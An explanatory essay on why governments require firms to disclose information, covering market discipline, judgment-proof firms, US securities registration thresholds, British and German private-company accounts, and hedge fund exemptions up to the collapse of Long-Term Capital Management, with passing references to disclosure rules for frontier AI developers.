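# Why governments make private firms disclose: investor protection, systemic risk and harms that are not financial

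## How can making a firm disclose information change what it does?

Governments often make firms reveal facts that the firms would rather keep private. A company that sells shares to the public has to publish its accounts. A chemical plant has to report what it releases into air and water, and a restaurant chain in the United States has to print calories on its menus. These are disclosure duties, which are legal obligations to give specified information to the public, investors or a government body. A disclosure duty does not itself limit what a firm does. The plant may still release whatever its permits allow, as long as it reports the amount. Legislators usually hope that it will release less, but it is not obvious how reporting would lead it to do so.

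Governments have practical reasons for choosing disclosure, even though it is an indirect method. Weil, Graham and Fung, in *Targeting Transparency*, observe that governments turn to it when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. Dalley (2007), in *The Use and Misuse of Disclosure as a Regulatory System*, adds that it leaves the regulator with much less to prove. To ban a practice, a regulator has to show that the practice does harm, that the ban will work and that its benefits exceed its costs. A disclosure duty leaves that judgement to whoever reads the report. Dalley also suggests that some industries may favour disclosure because it keeps stricter rules away.

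Public disclosure makes information available to anyone, while confidential reporting gives it to a regulator, which may not publish it. A private firm has private owners, its shares do not trade publicly, and securities law does not require it to file periodic public reports. Other laws can still require it to disclose information publicly. For example, a privately owned chemical plant reports its toxic releases like any other chemical plant.

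Non-financial risk is the risk that a firm's activity injures people, property or the environment, rather than the risk that its investors or lenders lose money. A leaking tank can create both, but it may make the neighbours seriously ill while shareholders lose only a few cents a share. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that a firm puts on others and does not pay.

### Four reasons for a disclosure duty

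Protecting investors is the oldest of the modern reasons for requiring disclosure. A firm's managers know more about it than investors do, and investors who suspect this demand a lower price to make up for what they cannot see. Standardised reports narrow the gap and let investors compare firms. US securities law, which dates from the years after the 1929 crash, is the model for most later schemes.

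Governments also want to guard against financial systemic risk, the risk that the failure of one bank or investment fund will cause others to fail. When a firm fails, its lenders go unpaid, and the assets it sells in a hurry fall in price for everyone else who holds them. A single lender can hardly detect this risk in advance because it sees mainly its own loans. An authority that collects reports from many firms can add up the loans. It often has reason to keep the reports confidential, since news that a fund is in trouble can start the panic the authority hopes to prevent.

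Other disclosure rules inform the people a firm may harm. Under the US Hazard Communication Standard, chemical makers and employers must tell workers about the toxic substances they handle, on the theory that a worker who knows the danger can demand higher pay for it. Lipton (2019), in *Not Everything is About Investors*, points out that employees, competitors and local communities have also long relied on the reports companies write for shareholders, because anyone can read them. They lose this source of information when a very large firm stays private.

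Finally, regulators need evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, lists three uses a government has for information from the developers of the most capable AI models: checking what it buys, deciding whether it needs further rules, and directing a small enforcement staff to the right firms. None of these uses requires the information to be public, and regulators do not always publish what they collect. Dalley notes, for example, that US laboratories that experiment on animals keep records for government inspectors.

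### From a report to a change in conduct

Disclosed information changes little until somebody acts on it. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) divide the process into six steps: a government creates the duty to disclose; the firm produces the information; users notice it and work out what it means for them; they act differently; the firm notices the change; and the firm responds. The process can fail at any step, and it may do no good even if every step happens. Their example is a shopper who reads a new cookie label and picks the brand with fewer calories but more saturated fat. The label has changed what the shopper buys, but without the effect on heart disease that Congress wanted.

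People usually think of disclosure as working through market discipline. Investors, lenders, insurers or customers learn of a risk and change their terms, and the firm adjusts to keep their money. In 1997 Los Angeles County began making restaurants post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. According to early research that Fung and colleagues summarise, revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, kitchens got cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Conditions were close to ideal for market discipline, because diners see the grade at the door, need no training to read it and can choose another restaurant nearby.

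The same authors found that schemes to publish medical errors had done much worse. Patients went on trusting their doctors and relatives, many arrived at the hospital without having planned to, and their insurance limited where they could go. Dalley argues that this kind of market discipline needs customers who care about the information and still have a choice to make, and a producer able to change. Understanding the risk matters less than one might expect. California requires a warning on products that contain a substance known to the state to cause cancer. The warning doesn't indicate how great the danger is, yet manufacturers reportedly reformulated products to avoid having to carry it.

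Few shareholders study a company's accounts, but analysts and professional traders do, and their buying and selling condenses hundreds of pages into a share price that everyone can read. Restaurants and hospitals lack this advantage. But the share price responds to what the owners stand to lose, so even a perfectly informed trader has little reason to value the shares less because of a danger to outsiders whom the firm will never have to compensate.

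Public pressure can come from people who have no dealings with the firm, such as residents, journalists, campaigners and voters. They can shame the firm, organise a boycott or press legislators to act. Most of them will not read raw data, so somebody has to make it easy to use. In the United States, environmental groups took the official figures on toxic releases, ranked the factories and let people search by zip code. The firm must also care about its reputation, which a supermarket chain probably does more than an obscure maker of industrial solvents. Campaigners also need leverage over the firm. US banks have to publish figures on their mortgage lending, and advocacy groups and the press used those figures, as did the Federal Reserve when it decided whether to approve bank mergers. Dalley credits the scheme with real changes in lending.

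A regulator can go further than any customer or campaigner in acting on a report, because it can order a change, fine the firm or withhold a permission the firm needs. Only a few people have to understand the report, and the agency can hire them. But the agency needs legal power to act on what they find. Without it, the agency can warn, persuade or ask the legislature for more power. It also needs some way to check what firms report. Bommasani and colleagues recall that tobacco companies distorted public understanding of smoking despite the evidence, and they want outside evaluators and whistleblower protection alongside any duty to disclose.

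Disclosure can also change a firm through its managers' attention, the only channel that needs no outside reader. A firm that must report a figure has to measure it first, and management writers have a saying that managers manage what they measure. Lipton (2018) makes the related point that having to collect and analyse information indirectly holds directors to certain standards of care.

Whether mandatory disclosure works has long been disputed. R Street Institute's *Imposing mandatory disclosure policies on businesses is a popular tool*, a commentary opposed to such policies, argues that the intended readers nearly always ignore the information, that long reports overwhelm them and that the costs burden small firms most. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, are more favourable to disclosure, but their analysis of 18 policies found that the information was often incomplete,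 incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who might use it. Jenkins (2026), in *Disclosure*, written for lawyers who draft company reports, assumes that hardly anyone reads these reports except plaintiffs' lawyers and a few others who do so for a living.

In *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures*, Lytton and Tucker (2026) accept that few ordinary investors read disclosures but argue that the benefit arises inside the firm. They interviewed 20 people with direct experience of disclosures at US mutual funds, including fund lawyers, compliance officers, trustees and former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces securities law. The interviewees said that each year lawyers compare what the fund does with what its prospectus promises, and can rein in a portfolio manager who has strayed from it. Jenkins quotes Lipton as concluding from the study that boards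 and managers would feel less obliged to oversee the business if companies reported twice a year instead of quarterly.

The evidence is suggestive, because it consists of what people who produce disclosures say about their own work and does not measure how investors fared. Lytton and Tucker also say that the discipline depends on a credible SEC and the threat of shareholder lawsuits. Measuring a problem does not by itself give a manager a reason to fix it. If a tank is leaking the firm's own product, the manager has a financial reason to repair it. If it is leaking waste into a neighbour's well, the motive has to come from conscience or from pressure by an insurer, a campaigner or an inspector.

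### What a precaution is worth to the firm

A firm may reject a precaution that would benefit society because the firm bears only part of the harm from an accident. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. This reduces expected harm by $100 million a year. But if the firm would bear only 10% of the harm, through damages, lost sales and higher insurance premiums, it would save only $10 million a year, which is less than the precaution costs, so it would have no financial reason to take it.

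Suppose the firm now has to disclose the danger and what it does about it. Insurers and customers respond by changing their terms, which makes the firm bear 30% of the harm. The precaution now saves the firm $30 million, more than its $20 million cost, so the firm takes it. If the firm bore only 20% of the harm, the saving would just equal the cost.

Insurers need to know what precautions a firm takes as well as what danger it poses. If they learn only of the danger, they will charge more whether or not the firm takes precautions, so the firm gains nothing by taking them. Shavell (1986) shows formally in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that insurance leads firms to take proper care where insurers can observe the care and tie the premium to it. Where they cannot, cover can make the firm more careless, as when an insurer cannot tell how well a utility trains the operators of its nuclear plant.

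Now suppose the harm would be $1 trillion and the firm is worth $50 billion. The precaution costs $1 billion a year and again cuts the chance of harm from 2% to 1%, which would save society an average of $10 billion a year. But the firm cannot lose more than its $50 billion, whatever a court awards, so the precaution is worth at most 1% of that to the firm, or $500 million a year. The firm would therefore decline the precaution even if every fact were public. To break even, it would have to bear 10% of the harm, but its entire worth equals only 5% of the harm.

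Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof. In Shavell's model, society does best with the level of care that minimises

x + p(x)L

where x is the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care and L the loss. A firm that must pay for any accident it causes, and that weighs only its average outcome, minimises x + p(x)y instead, where y is its assets and y is smaller than L. Whatever part of the loss exceeds y drops out of its calculation. Someone with $30,000, in Shavell's illustration, treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

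A negligence rule is gentler and helps a little. The court excuses a firm that has taken proper care, so the precaution would remove the firm's whole expected liability, which is 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion. The precaution also costs $1 billion, so the firm breaks even, and a slightly smaller firm would still decline to take it.

Voluntary insurance does not close the gap either. If the firm bought full cover, 95% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. Shavell (2005) shows that a firm indifferent to risk buys no cover, and therefore turns to rules that require a minimum of assets or insurance. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues for compulsory cover against catastrophes from the most advanced AI, because markets discipline firms least over large accidents that harm people other than their customers. Trout works for an AI insurance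 company and so has an interest in the answer, though the reasoning follows Shavell's. An insurer with less than $1 trillion to draw on would run into the same limit as the firm.

The example assumes that everyone knows the odds and agrees on them, which is seldom true of a new technology. It assumes that the firm considers only expected money, ignoring any scruples its managers have and the chance that they or their families will be among the victims. It also assumes that nobody can make the owners pay for harm the firm's assets don't cover, or send anyone to prison. Finally, it assumes that the firm must pay for the precaution every year. If the firm could pay $1 billion once for a precaution that lasted ten years, it would save more than $4 billion before discounting, so it would buy it.

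Shavell's limit applies to the money a firm can lose. A regulator with the power to order the $1 billion precaution can do so even if the firm would not profit from it. But the regulator has to know that the danger exists and what would reduce it, and often only the firm can provide that information.

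## Why does securities law make some companies disclose and leave others private?

Before 1933, no federal law required an American company to tell investors anything when it sold them shares. Congress changed this with two statutes that still shape the system. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company that offers securities to the public to register the offering and describe its business, accounts and risks. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers later trading between investors. It requires companies listed on a stock exchange to keep reporting, now through an annual report, quarterly updates and prompt notices of major events. A company with these continuing duties is called a reporting company.

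Neither statute lets the SEC block an offering just because it is a bad investment. A company may sell shares in a hopeless venture as long as it describes it honestly.

### The case for making companies talk

Enriques and Gilotta explain in *Disclosure and Financial Market Regulation* (2014) that disclosure helps investors value a company, keeps better-informed traders from exploiting them, and restrains managers and controlling shareholders. For example, a chief executive who owns an office building is less likely to rent it to the company at twice the market rate if the lease has to appear in the annual report.

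The standard argument for requiring disclosure by law, rather than leaving investors to demand it themselves, comes from the law professor John Coffee's *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System* (1984). Suppose an analyst spends $100,000 finding out that a mining company has overstated its reserves. The analyst can profit by selling the shares, but the selling pushes the price down, and other investors benefit from the more accurate price without paying for the research. Because analysts capture only part of the value of their research, they do too little of it. Several analysts may also spend money finding the same fact, which the company could have published once at small cost.

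Companies have reasons to publish too little. If a manufacturer reveals that one product line earns most of its profit, competitors learn which market to enter. The manufacturer then loses profit, but much of that loss is a gain to competitors and to customers who pay lower prices. Its figures also help investors value other companies in the industry, and it earns nothing for this. A company that weighs only its own costs and benefits will therefore withhold some information that investors as a group would gain from knowing.

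In *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors* (1984), Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel doubted that any of this showed a need for compulsion, arguing that investors pay less for shares in companies that stay silent. Suppose five companies have shares worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20. If none of them discloses anything, investors will pay the average, $60, for each. The $100 and $80 companies then gain by proving what they are worth. The average of the remaining three is $40, so the $60 company discloses too, and then the $40 company, until only the $20 company has nothing to gain from disclosure. A law against fraud is enough to make this process work if companies can prove their worth at little cost and investors know that they have the information. Easterbrook and Fischel also noted that many companies published accounts before 1933, and that early studies of share returns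 had found little sign that the new laws made investors better off. They saw some possible advantages in compulsion, such as a standard format.

Coffee replied that managers decide what to disclose, and their interests can differ from the shareholders'. Managers who plan to buy the company themselves, for example, want its share price to be low. But Schwartz, a law professor at the University of Colorado, notes that Coffee still thought the theory of voluntary disclosure had some validity for initial public offerings. At that point the company needs investors' money and has to persuade them. When investors later trade the shares among themselves, the company receives nothing from the sales and has less reason to keep disclosing information. The argument for compulsory annual reports is therefore stronger than the argument for a compulsory prospectus.

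Some of the best evidence on the dispute comes from 1964, when Congress extended the reporting rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared these companies with similar ones that already had to report. Between the first proposal and the date the law took effect, shares in the most affected companies returned between 11.5% and 22.1% more than the comparison group. Investors evidently expected the reports to be worth more to them than the reports would cost the companies. The result counts against the sceptics, though it does not measure gains or losses to people who did not own the shares.

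### Investors who can look after themselves

The 1933 Act exempts transactions "not involving any public offering" but does not define a public offering. Ralston Purina, a maker of animal feed and cereals, relied on this exemption when it sold nearly $2 million of stock to its employees between 1947 and 1951. The company said it offered shares only to "key employees", but in one year these numbered about 500 of its 7,000 staff. Buyers included a stenographer, an electrician and a bakeshop foreman.

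In *SEC v. Ralston Purina Co.* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company and held that an offering is private if the people who receive it do not need the Securities Act's protection. The number of people does not settle the question, so an offer to a few employees can be public if they cannot get the kind of information that a registration statement would contain. The company has to prove that they can. An executive who sees the accounts every month would pass this test, but a stenographer probably would not.

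The test was fair but hard to apply, because a company could not be sure before a sale that a court would agree with its judgment of every buyer. In 1982 the SEC adopted Regulation D, a set of exemptions that give companies more certainty. A company may now sell to any number of "accredited investors" without registering the offering or giving them any prescribed information. Banks, funds and other institutions can qualify, as can a person who has earned more than $200,000 in each of the last two years, or $300,000 with a spouse, or who has a net worth above $1 million excluding the family home.

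Wealth is a rough substitute for the ability to protect oneself, which is what the Court asked about. A large pension fund investing $100 million can insist on seeing the accounts and decline to invest if the company refuses. A retired dentist with $1.2 million may be able to survive a loss but has little power to demand anything. The thresholds have also not kept up with prices. According to PE Hub's *Gensler eyes accredited investor, shareholder of record reforms*, inflation alone has increased the number of accredited investors by 550% since 1982. Hedge funds long relied on the same presumption that wealthy people can protect themselves.

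In 2025, companies and investment funds made more than 34,000 exempt offerings under Regulation D and raised nearly $2.4 trillion. Fraud laws still apply to these sales, so a private firm may not lie to its investors. But the firm and its investors can agree on what it will disclose to them, and nobody else has a right to see that information.

### Counting shareholders

A company must file regular reports with the SEC if it lists its shares on an exchange or registers a public offering. Section 12(g) of the 1934 Act, which Congress added in 1964, can also require reports from a company that has chosen neither. Until then, a company with thousands of shareholders could avoid regular reports if its shares traded only through dealers. The SEC had asked Congress to close this gap in 1946, proposing a trigger of 300 shareholders and $3 million in assets. In a special study of the securities markets,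 the SEC (1963) again recommended 300 holders. Congress chose 500, for companies with more than $1 million in assets.

The SEC later raised the asset figure to $10 million, but the 500-holder limit lasted until 2012. The limit put pressure on technology companies that paid their staff partly in shares or options. Google passed it in 2003 and filed for its public offering the next April. In 2011 Facebook raised $1 billion through Goldman Sachs from the bank's clients outside the United States. Facebook expected to pass 500 holders that year and listed in May 2012.

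A month before that listing, the Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act, or JOBS Act, loosened the rule. According to *SEC Special JOBS Act Report on Issuer Registration under Section 12(g)*, a summary of a study by SEC staff, an unlisted company now need not register if it has fewer than 2,000 holders of record, of whom fewer than 500 are not accredited. Congress also excluded most shares that employees receive as pay from the count. As Widener Law noted, the staff found that about 87% of the companies then reporting because of section 12(g) would not have had to register under the new limit. The staff also cited research suggesting that having fewer reporting companies might be a good thing.

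A "holder of record" is a name on the company's share register. A fund or special purpose vehicle (a company or partnership that exists to hold one investment) normally counts as one holder, however many people have put money into it. Suppose a private firm's shareholders include 300 investment funds with 100 investors each, 20 special purpose vehicles with 4,000 investors in total, and 10,000 employees who received shares as pay. About 44,000 people have a stake in the firm, but only the 320 funds and vehicles count as holders under section 12(g). The firm could grow to any value without coming near the limit, especially since private firms usually reserve the right to refuse share transfers.

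An SEC rule meant to prevent abuse counts the people behind a vehicle if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the arrangement's main purpose is to avoid registration. A fund that exists to pick investments has another purpose, so the rule does not cover it. The JOBS Act required the SEC to examine whether it needed stronger powers to enforce the rule. SEC staff concluded that its existing powers were adequate, although the agency had seldom used the rule and the courts had said little about it.

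The treatment of employees is hard to reconcile with the Ralston Purina decision. The Court thought that ordinary staff needed the Act's protection, yet a firm can now have any number of them as shareholders without having to report publicly. A separate SEC rule fills part of the gap by requiring a private firm that sells its staff more than $10 million of shares in a year to give them financial statements, which are not made public.

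### Should size be the trigger?

Using the number of shareholders to decide which companies must disclose makes sense if disclosure is meant only to protect shareholders. A firm with one owner has no outside investor to inform, even if it employs 100,000 people. Some scholars think this purpose is too narrow. Donald Langevoort and Robert Thompson (2013), in *"Publicness" in Contemporary Securities Regulation after the JOBS Act*, argue that securities law has also served to hold large and powerful companies to account, and that the number of record holders is a poor way to identify them. Hillary Sale (2011), in *The New "Public" Corporation*, similarly argues that a company becomes public in a wider sense when journalists, legislators and citizens scrutinise it because its decisions affect them.

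For most of the twentieth century the two purposes rarely conflicted, because a company that wanted a lot of capital usually had to sell shares to the public. Elisabeth de Fontenay (2017), in *The Deregulation of Private Capital and the Decline of the Public Company*, describes how this changed as Congress and the SEC made it easier to raise money privately. She adds that private firms and their investors benefit from public companies' disclosures, because they use those companies' share prices and accounts to value private shares. If enough companies stay private, everyone will have less of this information.

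Private firms make up much of the economy. Gözlügöl and Ringe (2025), in *Private Companies*, quote estimates that in 2010 they accounted for 68.7% of private-sector employment and 58.7% of sales in the United States. Most were tiny, but 86.4% of firms with at least 500 employees were private. Gözlügöl and Ringe want governments to separate disclosure meant for workers, consumers and the wider public from securities law, and to require it from some private firms as well. Otherwise, a listed company can sell its dirtiest plants to a private buyer, who can keep running them without disclosing their pollution.

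Reformers have proposed narrow and broad changes to the trigger for disclosure. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, would keep the shareholder count but make it harder to avoid. They would count the investors behind special purpose vehicles, narrow the exemption for employees and limit how much a firm can raise under Regulation D before it has to report. Moini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, prefers additional triggers such as valuation, revenue or number of employees, since a company with 200 institutional shareholders could be worth $500 billion and still not have to report. A company that met one of these triggers would file the usual reports without having to list its shares. Senator Jack Reed introduced a similar bill in 2022, but Congress did not pass it.

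Valuation and revenue are also imperfect triggers. A private firm has no daily share price, so its valuation comes from occasional funding rounds, in which new investors often receive better terms than existing ones. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) examined 135 American start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion and found that these were on average 48% above fair value. Revenue is easier to verify, but a young firm can spend billions on a risky technology before it sells much. A rule triggered by either measure would catch more firms than a rule based on just one, though firms close to any fixed threshold would still have a reason to stay just under it.

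Opponents also question the principle. Moini acknowledges that Cargill, Koch and Mars grew very large as private companies without apparent harm to the country, and argues only that AI is different because so many other businesses are coming to depend on it. There is also little reason to assume that private firms behave worse because they are less visible. Gözlügöl and Ringe cite research finding that independent private firms pollute less than comparable public ones. And an annual report written for investors may contain little of what other people want to know. Moini accepts this, saying that securities law is the wrong tool for AI safety.

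### Britain and Germany

Elsewhere, private firms have published accounts for decades. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires a limited company to file annual accounts with the official registrar, Companies House, whether it has one shareholder or 5,000. Anyone can read the accounts online.

The usual justification is that companies should file accounts in return for limited liability. If a limited company fails, its suppliers and lenders generally cannot claim the owners' personal property, so they should at least be able to see what the company has. The Act is consistent with this idea, because it generally exempts an unlimited company, whose owners are liable for its debts, as long as the company does not belong to a group with limited ones. Small family-controlled companies in Britain could keep their accounts private until the Companies Act 1967 ended their exemption. Small companies may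 still leave the profit and loss account out of the public file.

Germany took a different route with its Disclosure Act of 1969, the *Publizitätsgesetz*. The law covers very large businesses, including partnerships and sole traders, even if their owners have unlimited liability. A business comes under it after meeting at least two of these tests on three successive annual balance sheet dates: total assets above €65 million, revenue above €130 million, and more than 5,000 employees. The reasoning was that so many people depend on a business this large that its finances are no longer a private matter. In 1967, the steelmaker Krupp, owned by one man, had needed government loan guarantees to survive.

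The German law already uses the trigger that American reformers want, and it avoids the valuation problem by relying on figures from the accounts. It also makes a concession to owners' privacy by letting sole traders and partnerships publish certain facts, including their revenue, wage costs and number of employees, instead of a full profit and loss account.

Publishing accounts can hurt a firm with ideas to protect. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, studied this using the size thresholds in European accounting rules and a later German crackdown on companies that had not been filing. They found that firms required to publish their accounts innovated less. Other firms in their industry learned from the accounts, but not enough to make up for the loss, and innovation became concentrated in a few large firms. The finding supports setting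 a high size threshold, as Germany did in 1969, and weakens the case for making every small company publish.

### The United States in 2026

American policy is moving away from wider disclosure. In 2022 the SEC, under chairman Gary Gensler, considered counting the investors behind pooled holdings, PE Hub reported, but it never proposed a rule. His successor, Paul Atkins, wants to attract companies to the public markets by requiring less of them once they list. In May the SEC (2026) proposed lighter disclosure for about 81% of public companies. The lighter rules would also cover newly listed companies for at least five years. The companies in the 81% are mostly small. Together they account for about 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* (2026), which described the plan as still pending in October. The securities scholar Georgiev (2026)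 urged the SEC not to adopt the plan in its current form, arguing that it would make limited disclosure permanent for most companies, when Congress had meant it as temporary help for new ones.

The SEC also wants to let more people invest in private firms. On September 30 it asked for comments on an exam that would let anyone aged 18 or over qualify as an accredited investor, whatever their wealth. Mondaq's *SEC Advances “Responsible Retailization” Through A Potential Accredited Investor Exam* (2026) describes a two-hour test of about 75 multiple-choice questions, with a pass lasting ten years. Mayer Brown's *Proposed Expansions To The Accredited Investor Definition For Natural Persons* (2026) records that Atkins has asked why the law should keep out a finance professor who earns $100,000 while presuming that an heir is better qualified. This is a reasonable complaint about using wealth as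 a test, but the Supreme Court asked whether buyers had access to information, and investors who pass the exam would still need the company to provide it.

The House of Representatives voted for a similar exam when it passed the INVEST Act by 302 votes to 123 in December 2025. The Senate had not approved the bill when Taft's *U.S. House Of Representatives Passes Bill To Expand Definition Of "Accredited Investor"* described it. The bill would also let a qualifying venture capital fund take 500 investors instead of 250, according to EIN Presswire's *House Passes Bipartisan Capital Formation Package* (2025). A newer House bill, still in committee when Mondaq's *Broadening Access To Private Markets* (2026) appeared, would accredit anyone who takes personal advice from a registered adviser or broker. None of these measures would require a firm to report because of its value or revenue.

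The SEC may soon have a Democratic member again. The Senate Banking Committee unanimously approved two nominees, one from each party. In *SEC Commissioner Nominees Move To Senate Floor Vote*, Alois (2026) expected the full Senate to confirm them by the end of the year.

A wider definition of accredited investor would also loosen section 12(g), even if Congress did not change its thresholds. A private firm must register once it has 500 holders who are not accredited, but it can have almost 2,000 who are. Each shareholder who became accredited by passing the exam would stop counting towards the 500 limit. A firm with 600 ordinary investors, which must report today, could remain private if 101 of them passed.

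## Why were hedge funds exempt from disclosure, and what ended the exemption?

A hedge fund is a privately organised investment pool for wealthy people and institutions. An adviser runs it, typically for a yearly fee plus a fifth of the profits, and often borrows to make bigger bets. By mid-1998, about 3,000 of these funds held between $200 billion and $300 billion of investors' money, and most of them published nothing.

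Hedge fund managers designed their funds to fit exemptions that Congress and the SEC had written for investors who were few or able to look after themselves. No American statute exempted hedge funds by name, and the securities laws did not define the term.

### Fitting the exemptions

A hedge fund avoided the Securities Act of 1933 by selling its shares privately to accredited investors. It avoided regular reports under the 1934 Act by keeping below 500 holders of record, then the limit. Two other statutes, both passed in 1940, apply specifically to the investment business.

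The Investment Company Act requires mutual funds, which take money from the general public, to publish what they own. It also limits their debts to about a third of their total assets, so a fund with $100 of its investors' money can owe at most $50. A hedge fund was exempt from these rules if it did not offer its shares to the public and either had no more than 100 investors or, from 1996, accepted only "qualified purchasers", such as individuals with at least $5 million in investments.

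The Investment Advisers Act requires the people who manage the money to register with the SEC, keep certain records and let SEC staff inspect them. But it exempted advisers who had fewer than 15 clients and did not advertise to the public or advise a mutual fund. In 1985 the SEC confirmed that a partnership counted as one client, so an adviser could run 14 funds with 499 wealthy investors in each, nearly 7,000 people in all, without registering.

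The exemptions left some duties in place. Fraud was illegal whether or not an adviser had registered. A fund that traded futures, which are standardised contracts to buy or sell something at a later date, usually had to file annual accounts with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees those markets.

In *Waking up to Hedge Funds*, MacHarg traces the exemptions to the ideas that some investors were sophisticated enough to do without the law's protection, and that some investment pools were so small or personal that federal oversight seemed impractical or unnecessary. Both ideas concern a fund's investors and have little to do with how much the fund borrows or what happens to everyone else if it can't repay.

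### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) opened in Connecticut in 1994. Its partners included two Nobel laureates and a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The fund earned its investors about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996.

Many of LTCM's trades were bets that the prices of two similar assets would move closer together. If one government bond was slightly cheaper than an almost identical one, LTCM could buy the cheaper bond, borrow and sell the more expensive one, and wait for the gap to close. The gap was usually tiny, so the trade was worth making only on a huge scale and with borrowed money.

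At the end of 1997 LTCM had $129 billion in assets, 28 times its own capital, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which consisted of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. With leverage of 28 to 1, a fall of less than 4% in the value of the assets wipes out that capital, unless the fund gains elsewhere.

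LTCM also held privately negotiated derivatives, contracts whose value depends on a price or interest rate, with a notional value of $1.3 trillion. If two firms swap fixed for variable interest payments on $100 million, the notional value is $100 million, but neither firm hands over that sum. The $1.3 trillion total is therefore a better guide to how much business LTCM did than to how much it could lose.

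LTCM partly chose its high leverage. At the end of 1997 it returned about $2.7 billion to investors, which left $4.8 billion of capital, and it apparently did not shrink its positions to match.

On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought the safest ones, so the price gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow grew wider. The fund lost $1.8 billion in August alone. It had spread its money over many countries but was making much the same bet in all of them. Its positions were so large that it could hardly sell them without pushing prices further against itself.

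On September 23, representatives of LTCM's largest lenders and trading partners met at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve hosted the talks and encouraged a deal but contributed no money.

The lenders could have survived without the rescue. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, cited estimates that LTCM's failure would have cost its 17 largest trading partners a total of $3 billion to $5 billion, with some firms losing $300 million to $500 million each. The eight American firms in the rescue had capital of between $4.7 billion and $42.7 billion. Regulators did not think any major creditor would have failed.

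Federal Reserve officials were more worried about the markets themselves. LTCM had about 20,000 transactions outstanding. If it had defaulted, the firms it traded with would all have rushed to sell the securities they held as collateral and to replace the contracts they had lost. Prices would have fallen for investors who had never dealt with LTCM, and some of them would then have had to sell too. The officials thought some markets might temporarily stop working.

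Nobody can test whether the officials were right, but if they were, most of the harm would have fallen on people who had no contract with LTCM and no right to see its accounts.

### Why the lenders did not stop it

Officials had assumed that banks' self-interest would lead them to restrain hedge funds. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told Congress that hedge funds were "strongly regulated by those who lend the money" days before federal officials went to Connecticut to examine LTCM's books.

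LTCM gave its lenders balance sheets and income statements, which revealed little about where its risks lay. Most lenders accepted this because they were impressed by the partners' reputations, wanted the business, and had grown relaxed about credit after years of prosperity. GAO found that some firms refused to deal with LTCM because they expected it to tell them too little, but others took their place.

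Collateral made the lenders feel safer than they were. If LTCM owed a bank $50 million on a contract at current prices, it posted about $50 million in safe bonds. But if LTCM defaulted and the market moved before the bank could replace the contract, the bank might need $70 million to replace it. Most lenders had not asked for collateral to cover this possible further loss.

Official reports also failed to show the danger. Each lender saw a small, well-secured loan to LTCM, and no authority added the loans together. Five of the largest American securities firms sent the SEC quarterly lists of their 20 biggest exposures in privately traded derivatives. No hedge fund appeared on the lists, because the firms had no material exposure to hedge funds beyond the collateral they held. Bank examiners gave LTCM little attention because it was not among any bank's largest credit risks. The CFTC received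 LTCM's own accounts, but these did not reveal the danger either.

Better information would have solved only part of the problem, because even well-informed firms want "to protect themselves but not the system as a whole", as the President's Working Group on Financial Markets put it. Suppose a bank earns $20 million a year from a fund's business and believes the fund has a 1% chance each year of failing and costing it $300 million. The bank's expected loss is $3 million a year, so it keeps the client. If the failure would also cost outsiders $10 billion, their expected loss is $100 million a year, which the bank has no reason to count.

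The Working Group nevertheless recommended more disclosure. It wanted the larger hedge funds to publish quarterly reports that included measures of how much they might lose in bad markets. The reports would leave out trading positions, which competitors could copy. Funds that traded futures could add this information to the accounts they already filed with the CFTC, but Congress would have to pass a law to require it from the rest. The Working Group also wanted listed companies to publish their material exposures to heavily indebted financial firms.

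It combined this with what it called indirect regulation. Bank and securities supervisors would press the firms they already oversaw to examine their borrowers more carefully, and would make capital rules reflect risk more closely. Indirect regulation addresses some of the harm that disclosure misses, because a supervisor can require a bank to be more careful than its profits would justify.

The Working Group considered regulating hedge funds directly and decided against it for the time being. Funds could move offshore, and LTCM's fund was already a Cayman Islands partnership. A single limit on leverage would also be a poor way to control risk, because a fund that owes 20 times its capital against short-term government bonds may be safer than one that owes twice its capital against shares in start-ups. The limit might also push managers towards riskier assets. Several securities firms were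 as indebted as LTCM. GAO gave their 1998 leverage ratios as 34 to 1 for Goldman Sachs, 30 to 1 for Merrill Lynch and 28 to 1 for Lehman Brothers.

It also rejected making hedge fund managers register as investment advisers. The Advisers Act existed to protect clients, and a hedge fund manager's clients could probably protect themselves.

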